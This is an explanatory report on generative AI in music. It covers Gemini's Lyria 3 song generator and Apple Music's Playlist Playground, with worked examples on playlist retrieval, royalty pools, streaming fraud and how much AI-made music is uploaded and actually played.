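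Gemini grew about as fast before Lyria 3 arrived as it did afterward. Google had reported 400 million monthly users in May 2025, and Gemini gained about 350 million more in the nearly nine months before the launch. It gained about another 250 million in the six months or so after. Both periods average roughly 40 million new users a month, so these figures are not evidence that music contributed to the growth. Music could still have had a small effect, or offset a slowdown that would otherwise have happened.

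When Gemini reached a billion users, Li reported that it was generating more than 150 million images a day, but gave no figure for music.

### Music generators in other assistants

Microsoft put a song generator in a general-purpose assistant before Google did. In December 2023, a month after Dream Track began, it added a Suno plug-in to its Copilot assistant. Users described a song to Copilot, and Suno's model made it. Amazon announced a similar arrangement in February 2025 for Alexa+, the generative AI version of its voice assistant, although the three largest record companies were suing Suno at the time.

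Microsoft and Amazon both relied on a startup's model. Google owns the model, the assistant and, through YouTube, one of the main places where people might publish the results. It can decide how many songs to give away, and it doesn't have to share subscription revenue with a company like Suno. But Google itself also has to answer for how the model was trained.

OpenAI may take the same route as Google. When Lyria 3 launched, The Decoder wrote that OpenAI was reportedly building a music generator for ChatGPT.

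## How Apple's playlist feature works

Playlist Playground is in the screen where Apple Music subscribers already made playlists by hand. They open the Library tab, tap the New Playlist button and type a mood, genre, activity or era into a search field. The app offers sample requests, such as "morning coffee music" and "disco songs that defined the 1970s". It then creates a playlist of 25 songs with a title and a description.

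Users can then rename the playlist, reorder its songs and add others that the app suggests, according to Apple's instructions. They can also change the playlist by typing another request, such as Engadget's example of removing any songs released before 2016. The finished playlist works like any other in Apple Music, so users can download it, play it from an Apple Watch, show it on their profile or invite friends to add songs.

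### Where and when people could use it

An Android beta with the feature came out in the same week as the developer beta of 16 February, 9to5Google (2026) reported. Apple released iOS 26.4 to all iPhone users on 24 March, according to iClarified (2026), but the update didn't include Playlist Playground everywhere. Apple's American release notes list the feature first among the changes to Apple Music, while its Irish notes for the same update leave it out.

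Access depends on the country of the Apple Music account, so changing an iPhone's region and language settings doesn't get around the restriction, according to iDrop News' *Apple Music Just Got a Huge AI Upgrade in iOS 26.4*. Users also need an internet connection and must turn on Sync Library, which keeps a subscriber's music collection the same across devices. Apple's instructions cover iPhones, iPads and Android phones, and Engadget also listed Apple's Vision headset. For Macs and Windows computers, Apple explains only how to make a playlist by hand.

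In late July, Apple still described Playlist Playground as a beta for the United States, in English only.

### From a sentence to a list of songs

Apple's release notes and instructions don't explain how the feature chooses songs. A common method for this kind of search turns both the request and the songs into vectors, lists of numbers that work like coordinates on a map. A good model puts a request for sad piano music close to recordings of sad piano music.

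Developers can train such a model on recordings paired with descriptions, adjusting it until each description is closer to its own recording than to the others. They can also use listening data, for example by moving two songs closer together if many people put them in the same playlists.

The service can calculate the vectors for its whole catalogue in advance. When a request arrives, it has to calculate only one new vector and look for the songs nearest to it. A usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

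$$\text{similarity}(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{s}) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{s}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{s}\|}$$

Here $\mathbf{q}$ is the vector for the request and $\mathbf{s}$ is the vector for a song. The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

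Suppose that each vector has just two numbers, for how calm and how wistful the music is. (Real vectors usually have hundreds, and a single number seldom has such a clear meaning.) The request "a mellow song for a rainy train ride" becomes (0.8, 0.6). The catalogue has three songs, and all the vectors have a length of 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing. The first song's vector is (0.6, 0.8), so its similarity to the request is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

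| Song | Vector | Similarity | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano ballad | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | none | 0.96 |
| Second ballad by the same singer | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | −0.15 for repeating a singer | 0.79 |
| Guitar song by a band the listener often plays | (1, 0) | 0.80 | +0.05 for taste | 0.85 |

If the playlist has room for two songs, ranking by similarity alone would put both ballads on it. Adjusting for taste and variety replaces the second ballad with the guitar song. A real service would do this on a larger scale, perhaps retrieving several hundred close matches, removing unsuitable ones, and then choosing and ordering 25 of the rest.

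Similarity works better for words like "mellow" than for strict conditions. A song with vocals can still score high on a request for instrumental music if it matches everything else. To enforce "no vocals" or "nothing before 2016", the service has to check information stored about each song, which works only if that information exists and is correct. Release dates are easy to store, but whether a song counts as "atmospheric" is much less clear-cut.

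Another approach uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to suggest songs or search terms, which the system then looks up in the catalogue. A system can also combine the two methods, using the language model to separate the strict conditions in a request from the general mood. Apple may use either method or both. It probably uses some kind of language model, if only to write the titles and descriptions.

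Engadget reported that Playlist Playground uses trending data and the user's listening history. But Apple's public instructions don't name the model, describe how it represents songs, or explain how it weighs popularity against personal taste.

### On the phone or on Apple's servers?

Reports disagree about where this work happens. Bloomberg and AppleInsider credited the feature to Apple Intelligence, Apple's brand for AI features that need its newer devices. Cult of Mac said the feature required an iPhone 15 Pro or later. 9to5Mac suggested that if the option was missing, the phone was probably still downloading Apple Intelligence models.

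Engadget and iDrop News instead reported that Playlist Playground runs as part of the Apple Music service and works on any iPhone that can install iOS 26.4. TechRadar also reported, in *Apple Music is getting two upgrades that Spotify has had for ages*, that users don't need Apple Intelligence.

The evidence strongly suggests that Playlist Playground runs mainly on Apple's servers. Apple's instructions cover Android phones, which can't run Apple Intelligence, and list an internet connection as a requirement. A phone may still do a minor part of the work, but the feature can't depend on the phone having Apple Intelligence models, since it works on Android. Apple also has less reason to keep this task on the device than it has with a search through someone's photos because, as iDrop News noted, making playlists from a widely available catalogue raises fewer privacy concerns.

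### What Spotify and YouTube already had

Spotify introduced a similar feature about two months before Apple did, and YouTube Music a week before. Spotify's version, Prompted Playlist, is in some ways more ambitious. Platformer's *How a new AI tool fixed my single biggest problem with Spotify* describes a large language model that assembles playlists using years of a person's listening data. A user could ask for music from their top artists of the last five years and then add "deep cuts I haven't heard yet" to the request. The playlists can also update themselves, whereas Apple's instructions describe a list that the user makes, edits and saves.

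YouTube's feature accepts spoken and written requests, according to RouteNote's *Plenty of DSPs are hopping on the AI playlist train*. It also seems to use listening history, mixing familiar artists with new suggestions.

Apple Music subscribers could already ask ChatGPT for playlists, but according to MacRumors' *Will Apple Music Get AI Playlists in iOS 27?* (2026), this was a poor substitute for a built-in feature. ChatGPT could search Apple's catalogue but couldn't see what the user had listened to, and the user had to add the playlist to Apple Music manually. On 11 February, MacRumors wondered whether Apple would add its own version in iOS 27, the next major update, but Apple released a beta of the feature five days later.

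### How well it follows requests

Terrence O'Brien of The Verge wrote the harshest early review. In *Apple Music's AI Playlist Playground Beta Struggles with Music Genre Understanding*, he asked for "atmospheric instrumental black metal to write to". This was a difficult request because black metal, a harsh style of heavy metal, usually has screamed vocals. Apple's playlist had vocals from the start and kept including them. It also strayed into electronic music and doom jazz, according to Briefly's summary of the review, *Apple's AI Playlist Playground is bad at music*.

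O'Brien gave YouTube Music the same request, and the first track with lyrics was the fifth, an exception on that playlist. This strengthens the criticism because a rival did noticeably better with the same difficult request. In a second test, O'Brien asked for modern ambient black metal from the American South. Apple's app returned only three songs and got the location of one wrong. O'Brien concluded that the feature doesn't understand "genre, time, or much of anything".

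Other reviewers were kinder. Cult of Mac found it "somewhat hit or miss" but a good starting point, and warned that a request for "new romantic music" might produce recent love songs instead of songs from the British New Romantic genre. *Apple Music's new Playlist Playground*, in AppleInsider, found that the playlists were usually coherent but kept to familiar songs unless the request was more specific. TWiT's request for Motown oldies worked well, but Motown's hits are famous and easy to identify.

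These are a few people's tests of an early release, and nobody seems to have compared the services on a large set of requests. The reviews are still fairly consistent. Playlist Playground handles broad requests for well-known music but struggles when a request combines an obscure genre with strict conditions. One would expect this if the service has plenty of listening data on hits but little reliable information about lesser-known recordings, though Apple hasn't confirmed the cause.

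### iOS 27 and Siri

Apple's next major update, iOS 27, changed little about Playlist Playground. MacRumors' *Apple Music Gains AutoMix Upgrades and More in iOS 27* (2026) reported that the main Apple Music changes Apple described in June were redesigned artist and album pages, better performance and an upgrade to AutoMix. AutoMix uses AI to blend the end of one song into the start of the next by matching their key and tempo, so it changes how existing recordings play without composing anything.

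iOS 27 also brought Siri AI, a rebuilt version of Apple's voice assistant. BGR's *5 New Apple Music Features Coming In iOS 27* described how users could ask it about an artist or have it play a song that a friend had recommended in a text message weeks earlier. In the first beta, however, it couldn't do what Playlist Playground does.

The update reached the public in mid-September, according to *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026). By 27 November, Siri may have caught up somewhat. *6 Ways To Find New Songs With Apple Music* (Adorno, 2026) included "Siri playlists" among the places to discover music. The name could refer to playlists that Siri makes on request or only to ones it recommends, so it isn't good evidence that Siri can now replace Playlist Playground.

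### Who earns money from a playlist

Apple needs a licence for every recording that Playlist Playground can choose. A subscriber's play normally earns royalties for the recording's owner and, separately, for the songwriters and their publishers. A new track from Gemini earns no such royalties, though musicians whose work helped train Lyria could still receive money for that use if Google's agreements provide for it.

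Playlist Playground doesn't necessarily increase what musicians earn overall. Streaming services typically set aside a share of their subscription revenue and divide it according to plays. Suppose this pool is $1,000 and subscribers play 100,000 songs, so each play earns one cent. If AI playlists lead the same subscribers to play 110,000 songs, the pool is still $1,000 and each play earns about 0.9 cents. Real contracts are more complicated, but under this system the feature raises total earnings only if it attracts subscribers or keeps some from leaving.

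Playlist Playground can easily change who gets the money. If it favours familiar songs, as AppleInsider found, it may direct more plays to artists who are already popular, giving them a larger share of the royalty pool. Independent musicians could lose income this way even if no AI-generated songs are involved.

### Whether Apple has its own music generator

Apple doesn't appear to have released anything like Lyria 3 in Gemini. In February, AppleInsider observed that Apple had kept generative AI inside larger creative tools, such as image generation in note-taking, rather than making the creation of art from nothing a main feature. Apple's release notes for iOS 26 through iOS 26.6 don't mention a tool that generates songs, nor do MacRumors' and BGR's accounts of Apple Music in iOS 27.

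The closest Apple feature to Lyria 3 is probably Session Players in Logic Pro, its music production software. Since 2024, these virtual musicians have been able to generate drum, bass and keyboard parts that follow a user's chords. They produce new music to accompany a song the user is already writing, but they don't turn a written description into a finished recording with vocals.

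## The main views on what the launches mean

Reviewers of Playlist Playground mostly complained that it chose the wrong songs. The launch of Lyria 3 added to a broader argument about what generated music is good for and how it harms musicians. Apple has a stake in that argument because Apple Music receives recordings that people generated with other companies' tools. There are four main views, and some people hold more than one. The people who hold them are often talking about AI music in general rather than about Gemini.

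### Google: songs that would not otherwise exist

Google presents music generation as similar to sending a card. Yawili and Hamed Torres suggested making an afrobeat track for the user's mother about childhood and her home-cooked plantains, and invited people to "add a fun, custom soundtrack to your daily life". Music Business Worldwide listed custom birthday cards and "a ballad from your pet's POV" among the intended uses.

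The case for this view depends on what would have happened without Gemini. Someone who wants a birthday song full of private jokes for a friend was probably never going to hire a songwriter, and no existing recording mentions the friend by name. The alternative was no song, so no musician has lost a sale. The friend will probably like the song because of who sent it, so it doesn't have to be very good. And most people can't write, play and record music, so a tool that does this for them lets them express something they otherwise couldn't.

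Google can also point to musicians who have worked with it. John Legend, Charli XCX and Demi Lovato were among the nine artists who lent their voices to Dream Track, according to Complete Music Update, a music business news site. Wyclef Jean used Lyria while developing a song. But these artists chose what to lend or how to use the tool, so their involvement isn't an endorsement of everything Google does with AI music.

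The birthday-song argument doesn't apply to all of Google's products. Google Cloud also sells Lyria to businesses, some of which might otherwise have paid a musician. Even in Gemini, the emphasis may be shifting from short clips to full songs, and Google now describes Lyria as a model that "helps you compose the songs you want to hear next". Someone who listens to their own generated songs on the way to work may spend less time listening to other things.

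### Streaming services: help people find music, and protect the royalties

Oliver Schusser, the vice president in charge of Apple Music, explained Apple's position in a Billboard interview published on 22 April, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*. He considers AI useful when it improves the service. In his view, people could always make a playlist for a club night or a music festival, and Playlist Playground makes this faster and easier. He doesn't want it to replace Apple's human experts, whose choices he says are "always going to be higher quality" than those of "robots or machines".

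Schusser doesn't object to people generating songs, and said making one with the interviewer would be fun. He sees a problem when people deliver AI recordings to streaming services and use bots or fake accounts to play them. Ross (2026), in *Apple Music says it demonetised two billion “fraudulent” music streams last year*, quoted him calling this a "zero-sum game".

Extra plays don't enlarge the royalty pool, so fake plays reduce what real ones earn. In the earlier example of a $1,000 pool and 100,000 plays, a fraudster whose bots added 10,000 plays of AI-generated tracks would collect about $91 that would have gone to everyone else. Apple therefore excludes manipulated plays, fines the suppliers responsible and returns the money to the pool. After a human review, it also removes AI-generated songs whose plays it finds are mostly fake, according to Apple's *Stay one step ahead of stream manipulation*.

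Deezer goes further. When it reported a rise in AI uploads, its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, said that the company was keeping fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists to ensure "the impact on the royalty pool remains minimal" (Deezer, 2025). Three weeks before the February launches, Lanternier described the approach as "transparency for fans and protecting the rights of artists and songwriters" (Deezer, 2026). By July, the company had decided to delete AI tracks that fraudsters used or that nobody had played for six months, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

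Apple and Deezer disagree about AI-generated songs that real people choose to play. If such a song gets 10,000 extra plays, other musicians lose about $91, the same as they would if the plays were fraudulent. Apple's Schusser accepts this, and sees nothing wrong with artists using AI, "even 100%". Deezer also pays for genuine plays of AI music, but tries to limit them by leaving the tracks out of its recommendations. Apple and Deezer both withhold money for fraud, not for the use of AI, so Ross's contrast in February between Google and the services "working to demonetise AI-generated music" was too simple.

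Both companies want AI use to be disclosed. Apple asks record companies and distributors to declare it separately for the recording, songwriting, artwork and video, and plans to show listeners "Made With AI" labels (Mendes, 2026, *Apple Music will soon get visible labels for AI-generated content*). But Schusser wants artists and songwriters to help Apple decide what counts as AI music, for example when a song's only AI-generated part is a backing vocal. In its open letter of 20 May, Apple argued that technology should amplify artists, not replace them (9to5Mac, *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’*), and called AI an "exciting opportunity" (Music In Africa, *Apple Music outlines AI measures in industry letter*).

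Spotify's position is less clear. It has said it will label AI artists and keep them out of its recommendations. But it also plans to sell a tool for making AI covers and remixes, perhaps for $4 to $5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). Spotify seems to treat AI music that others upload differently from AI music that it sells itself.

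### Objecting musicians: our work, without our consent

Musicians who object to products like Lyria say that AI companies trained their models on recordings without asking, and that the models' output competes with the people who made those recordings.

A group of independent musicians who are suing Google argue that "Google's conduct is different" from that of other AI companies, as Complete Music Update reported. Google has the money and contacts to license millions of songs, which a startup might plead it lacked. It owns YouTube, runs Content ID (a system that recognises copyrighted material in uploaded videos) and has dealt with record companies and distributors for years. The musicians conclude that Google copied their work without licences because this "was faster and cheaper". Google replied that they can't prove it used their songs and that YouTube's terms would permit this use anyway,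 according to Ferra.ru's *Google использовала песни с YouTube для обучения ИИ* (2026).

Google's supporters ask what harm one birthday song does, but the musicians' complaint is about how Google built the model that produced it. They think Google should have paid for the work it used, even if the song never costs them a sale.

The second complaint is that competition from AI music will reduce creators' income. A podcaster who needs theme music can now generate it instead of paying a composer. CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators, and the consultancy PMP Strategy estimated that AI puts nearly 25 per cent of creators' revenues at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion. Deezer, which took part in the study, cites this figure when arguing for action. Licensing would address the first complaint but not necessarily the second, because a composer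 can lose work to a fully licensed model as easily as to an unlicensed one.

Record companies share the musicians' objection to unlicensed training, but they disagree about which AI companies to work with:

- Warner, BMG and Believe partnered with Suno on the v6 models it released in September, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). Warner had sued Suno two years earlier. Believe also works with Google on Flow Music.
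- Universal Music Group (2026) announced a licensing deal the next day with ElevenLabs, an AI audio company. Fans will be able to make remixes and mashups of songs by artists who agree to take part.
- Reservoir, a music company, sued Suno in October over songs that include recordings by Joni Mitchell, Johnny Cash and Madonna, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026). It sued the AI company Anthropic separately on the same day.

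A record company can consistently sue one AI company and license another, because in both cases its position is that AI developers need permission and have to pay for it. Angelo (2026), in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, described the licences as a way to turn AI companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers. They are also a bet that fans will find the technology less mysterious once they have played with it. Stenlund (2026), in *Skivbranschen tvingas närma sig AI-musik*, presented the change as more reluctant, with record companies that had long been sceptical now feeling forced to cooperate.

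Independent musicians could still lose out from such deals. Complete Music Update noted that even if Google has agreements with the largest record companies, these may not cover people who release their own work. It also pointed out that a victory for the musicians could help Google against its smaller rivals. If every AI company needs licences, Google will probably get them most easily because it already has relationships across the music industry.

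### The doubters: people care who made the music

Some observers think both the hopes and the fears are exaggerated because few people want AI-generated music. Erik Barmack (2026) made this case in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, published in August in the entertainment newsletter The Ankler, by comparing AI songs with the videos people made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The technology was astonishing and the supply almost limitless, but not many people wanted to watch. Barmack argued that music is even harder for AI because fans don't only love songs but also "fall in love with artists."

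If that is right, better models won't solve the problem. Fans follow a singer's career, go to the concerts and connect the songs with the singer's life. A generated song can sound just as good and still offer none of this. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Lucian Grainge glaubt nicht daran, dass KI echte Musiker:innen ersetzen wird*, reported that Grainge, who runs Universal, also doesn't believe AI will replace real musicians.

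The doubters predict that most people will soon tire of making songs, and that people don't want to hear AI songs by strangers. The second prediction could be right even if the first is wrong. For example, someone might make a song for every family birthday for years and never play anyone else's.

Schusser offered some support for the first prediction. He called giving customers tools to play with music "a wonderful idea", but said "most customers are pretty lean-back", meaning they want to press a button and hear something they like. This could also count against the second prediction. Someone who plays background music while cooking and never looks at the artist's name may not notice or care that no human made it. If so, AI could replace a lot of anonymous piano music without reducing famous singers' audiences, and the musicians most at risk would be those listeners don't know by name.

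People who doubt that there is much demand for AI music today disagree about whether demand will grow. Schusser said that people listened to very little AI music on Apple Music, but that "we're just at the beginning" and it could grow. Grainge's company is investing in the idea that fans will want to use AI themselves. That investment fits with his confidence in human artists, since a remix tool is only attractive if people already love the singers whose songs they can remix.

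### Three questions that divide the views

**How much do people use and hear AI music?** Google's view gains support if people mostly make songs for themselves and their friends and still listen to musicians as much as before. The streaming services' concern about royalties is stronger if AI tracks arrive in large numbers and attract many fake plays. Musicians who object would have a better case on competition if listeners or businesses choose AI tracks over human recordings. The doubters are right if most people stop making songs after a few tries and hardly anyone plays other people's AI songs.

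**Did Google have permission to train on the music?** If it did, the complaint about consent fails against Lyria, but the complaint about competition remains. If it didn't, and the law required permission, the musicians have a strong case even if people only use Gemini's songs for harmless things like birthday presents. The answer matters much less to the doubters, since a model's legal status doesn't affect whether people want its songs. It matters somewhat to the streaming services. Deezer has signed a public statement on AI training in support of creators, but its rules on fraud and recommendations would make sense even if every AI company had a licence.

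**Can anyone tell which music is AI-made?** Streaming services can label an AI recording or leave it out of recommendations only if they or its supplier can identify it. The doubters' argument depends on listeners knowing too, since people can't choose human musicians if they don't know which ones are human. If AI tracks pass unnoticed, musicians have more reason to fear competition from them. Google's argument is the least affected while a song is shared only among friends, who usually know where it came from, but it becomes weaker once someone uploads the song to a streaming service under an invented artist's name.

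## How much AI music is made and how much is heard

Fully AI-generated tracks now make up between a third and a half of the new music arriving at Apple Music and Deezer, but people on those services hardly play them. Songs from Gemini may barely appear in these figures, since most songs made for occasions such as birthdays presumably stay in family chats. The amount of AI music therefore depends on which of four stages one measures: how much people make, upload to streaming services, listen to, or hear in place of music they would otherwise have played or paid for. There is less evidence for each successive stage, and hardly any for the last, which matters most to musicians.

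### Songs made with Lyria 3

Google seems to have published only one count. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told investors in late April that Lyria 3 had generated "over 150 million songs" since launching in Gemini (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*). The launch that Yawili and Hamed Torres announced was on 18 February, so the count covers about ten weeks, or a little over 2 million songs a day. Gemini had 900 million monthly users by May, which works out to about one song for every six users over the whole period.

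The average doesn't show how many people used the feature. If each user made one song, 150 million people used it. If each made five, 30 million did, or about 3 per cent of Gemini's users. At the other extreme, a free user who made the maximum of 10 clips every day would have made 700 by late April, so about 214,000 such users could have produced the whole total. This is very unlikely, but the published total doesn't rule it out.

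The count also doesn't show how many songs people kept. Gemini returns a finished track for every request, so someone who generates a song four times to get a better chorus presumably adds four to the total. A running total also can't show whether use lasted or faded once the feature was no longer new. Two weeks at 5.5 million songs a day followed by eight weeks at 1.3 million a day would give about 150 million, but so could ten weeks of steady growth. Pichai's wording leaves it unclear whether the total includes songs that people made with Lyria 3 outside Gemini, for example in YouTube's Dream Track.

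People generate far more images than songs with Google's AI. In May, Pichai (2026) said in *I/O 2026* that people had generated more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana models, over 300 times the number of songs made with Lyria 3. Nano Banana had been available for longer, so daily rates are a better comparison. In August, Gemini was generating more than 150 million images a day, about as many as the songs Lyria 3 had made in its first ten weeks. Part of the gap exists because images are useful for more kinds of work, people can judge them at a glance, and free users could make only 10 songs a day.

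According to the same speech, Google had put its SynthID watermark on 60,000 years of audio. Nearly all of that must be something other than the 150 million songs, probably mostly speech. The songs would play for about 143 years if each lasted 30 seconds, and for less than 900 years even if each lasted three minutes.

Google doesn't appear to have updated the song count since April. In July, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, gave a new total for Gemini's users and said that the number of people making videos in the app each day had risen 40 per cent since May, when Google launched a new video model. He gave no figure for music, and neither did Constantin when Lyria 3.5 arrived in September. Companies like to announce impressive numbers, so the lack of a music figure is evidence that music has not become one of Gemini's big successes, but it is weak evidence because an earnings call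 has room for only a few products.

### Whether music made people use Gemini more

People seem to use Gemini more than they used to. In May, Pichai said that daily requests had grown more than sevenfold in a year, while monthly users rose from 400 million to 900 million, so requests per monthly user roughly tripled. But Gemini had no Lyria feature for the first nine months of that year. Two weeks before the music launch, Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* had already reported "significantly higher engagement per user" and linked it to the Gemini 3 model.

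Gemini's user numbers don't show how much people use Lyria 3 either, because the app was growing about as fast before the launch as afterward. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) covers a year that began almost four months before Lyria 3 arrived. Alphabet had its best quarter ever for consumer AI subscriptions in the first quarter of 2026, but music generation was available for less than half of that quarter, and subscribers were paying for much more than a higher song limit.

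The number of songs also limits how much music could have contributed. At 2 million songs a day against 150 million images, music would be a small share of creative requests and an even smaller share of all Gemini use, which includes homework and email.

The launch offers a rough way to compare people who had the feature with similar people who didn't, because Gemini made music in Spanish but not in Italian. Suppose Spanish-speaking users spent an average of 10 hours a month in the app in January and 10.6 hours in March, while Italian-speaking users went from 10 hours to 10.5. The calculation would be:

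$$\text{effect of music} = (10.6 - 10) - (10.5 - 10) = 0.1 \text{ hours}$$

Both groups used the app more, but only six minutes a month of the increase would be due to music. This estimate assumes that the two groups' use would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and Italians who write to Gemini in English would make it less accurate. A more reliable test would hide the "Create music" button from a random sample of users for a few months. Google may well have run such a test, but it hasn't published one.

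Outside companies that track app use could look for a jump in Gemini use around 18 February, but no such estimate seems to be public. The Star reported that the feature came to the web version first and to phones over the following days, so any jump may be spread over several days. It could also have come from other features that Google added that month.

Even less data is available for Playlist Playground, because Apple doesn't appear to have released any usage figures. The number of playlists made would help, but it would be more useful to know how many subscribers made a second one a month later and whether they then listened for longer. Even if the feature is popular, it might only save people the trouble of making the same playlists by hand.

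### Spotify's shares and its response

Investors reacted only slightly to Google's announcement. Spotify's shares briefly lost that day's gains, according to the Bloomberg story in The Star, and shares in Sirius XM, an American radio company, also slipped. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, the agency's research arm, wrote that they didn't expect the launch to be "a deal-breaker for Spotify", but that it could force the company "to launch an AI mixing feature soon".

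The prediction was roughly right about the product but wrong about the timing, since Spotify plans to launch its tool for AI covers and remixes in the first quarter of 2027, about a year after the note. It's also doubtful that Google pushed Spotify into making it. By the spring, several music generators and streaming services had said they wanted to let fans remix existing songs, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). Record companies were already signing licences that moved in this direction before Lyria 3 came out. Gemini also doesn't remix recordings, so Spotify's tool wouldn't be a direct response to it.

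### How many AI tracks reach streaming services

Deezer has published the longest series of figures. Its software checks tracks for the usually inaudible traces that AI models leave in the audio they generate. Deezer says the software misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. If those rates are right, errors hardly affect the upload figures, at least for the generators Deezer knows well. It names Suno and Udio as examples, but not Lyria.

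The early figures in the table below come from The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026), the August 2025 and spring 2026 figures from Michigan Public, and the January 2026 figures from Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer*. The latest figures come from a company announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

| Date | Fully AI tracks a day | Share of Deezer's daily uploads |
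|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | – | about 10% |
| April 2025 | – | 18% |
| August 2025 | nearly 30,000 | about 20% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| Spring 2026 | – | about 44% |
| June 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% at the peak |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

Most of this rise, the increase from 10 to 39 per cent, happened before Gemini could make music, so Lyria 3 can't have caused that part. Even after February, its 30-second clips were poorly suited to streaming services. Deezer says its software can often identify which model made a track, so the company could probably work out how many uploads come from each AI company, but it hasn't published that breakdown.

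The Next Web wrote that AI songs made up more than half of June's uploads, but Deezer specified that this happened "on peak days", so the average for the month may have been lower. AI tracks also seem to have mostly added to human uploads rather than displaced them. In January, 60,000 AI tracks a day made up 39 per cent of uploads, which implies about 94,000 other tracks a day. In June there were still around 90,000.

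Deezer's totals are harder to reconcile with the 90,000 AI tracks a day it reports receiving. It tagged over 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and had detected over 42 million by the end of August 2026. That leaves about 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or nearly 118,000 a day. One possible explanation is that Deezer also checked older uploads and found AI tracks it had missed.

Apple's figure is similar but less detailed. Schusser said in April that more than a third of the tracks delivered to Apple Music were "100% AI", according to AppleInsider. Apple checks suppliers' declarations with its own detection software but hasn't published the software's error rate. Barmack gave the same figures in August, apparently repeating Schusser's. Distributors usually send a recording to several services at once, so many of Apple's AI tracks are probably the same ones Deezer counted.

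### Why so many uploads get so few plays

Schusser said AI music made up less than 0.5 per cent of listening on Apple Music, adding that he was rounding. Apple wrote in an open letter in May that AI music was significantly less than 1 per cent of plays, according to 9to5Mac. On Deezer, the share is between 1 and 3 per cent, including plays by bots.

It is tempting to conclude that listeners have tried AI music and rejected it. But an upload share counts every new track equally, while most plays go to older songs and a few new hits. Consider a small service whose subscribers play a million songs in a month. During that month it receives 1,000 new songs, half of them AI-generated:

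| Songs | Number | Average plays | Total plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs from earlier months | many | varies | 800,000 |
| New songs by well-known artists | 10 | 19,010 | 190,100 |
| Other new songs by people | 490 | 10 | 4,900 |
| New AI songs | 500 | 10 | 5,000 |

In this example, AI songs make up 50 per cent of uploads and 0.5 per cent of plays, similar to the real figures, yet the average AI song gets exactly as many plays as the average song by an unknown musician. Almost all new music by unknown artists goes unheard, whether a person or AI made it. To find out whether listeners avoid AI songs, a streaming service would have to compare them with human-made songs by equally unknown artists that had the same promotion. Neither Apple nor Deezer has published that comparison.

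Deezer's figure is also low partly because of its rule against recommending AI tracks, which the company acknowledges drastically limits how many people come across them. Apple hasn't announced a general rule like this, so its low share is somewhat better evidence of what listeners choose for themselves. But Apple's editors also influence what people hear, and they may prefer human musicians.

Deezer first applied the rule in 2025, when it took AI songs out of its playlists partly to see how many people would play them unprompted, Michigan Public reported. The company had wondered whether a new musical scene was emerging or young people were switching to a new kind of music. It found neither, and about 70 per cent of the plays were fraudulent.

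### How much of the listening is real

Deezer later raised its estimate, saying that up to 85 per cent of plays of fully AI-generated tracks were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8 per cent across its whole catalogue. If bots added 20,000 plays to the AI songs in the example above, the songs' share of all plays would rise from 0.5 to about 2.5 per cent, and 80 per cent of their plays would be fake. AI songs can therefore gain a larger share of plays without more people listening to them.

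If 85 per cent of AI plays are fake, the real ones make up between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all plays on Deezer. With the earlier estimate of 70 per cent, the range is 0.3 to 0.9 per cent. These figures are rough because the fraud rates are from 2025 and the listening share is from 2026. But they are close to Apple's figure, so it is fairly likely that genuine listening to AI music makes up a few plays in every thousand on both services.

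Deezer's figures imply that at least two-thirds of fake plays were of music not made with AI. Fake plays of AI tracks would be at most about 2.6 per cent of all plays, while fake plays of every kind were 8 per cent. Fraudsters can produce songs cheaply with AI, but bots can play human recordings just as easily.

Apple reports much less fraud than Deezer, with manipulated plays "well below 1%" of the total on its service. Schusser credited financial penalties with a 60% reduction over time. The two billion fraudulent plays that Apple refused to pay for in 2025 were worth about $17 million in royalties, according to Mixmag Asia, or a little under a cent each. That total covers all music, not only AI tracks. Apple and Deezer may define fraud differently, or one may be better at catching bots. Apple Music also has no free tier, which probably makes fake accounts more expensive to run.

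One recent finding seems to contradict the tiny listening figures. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reported that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57 per cent had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. But one track is a low bar. If a fraction $p$ of the songs people save are AI-generated and someone has saved $n$ songs, the chance of having at least one AI song is

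$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.3 per cent, a collection of 280 songs has a 57 per cent chance of including at least one AI song. People don't pick songs at random, but the example shows that most listeners can own an AI song even when AI songs are very rare. Detection errors also matter more for collections than for uploads. A detector that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 human songs has a nearly 10 per cent chance of flagging at least one in a collection of 1,000.

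Deezer contrasted this result with its survey, in which 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had no AI music in their playlists. The two figures come from different groups, so they can't show exactly how many people are mistaken. Still, if the new subscribers are at all typical, quite a few people have saved an AI song without knowing it.

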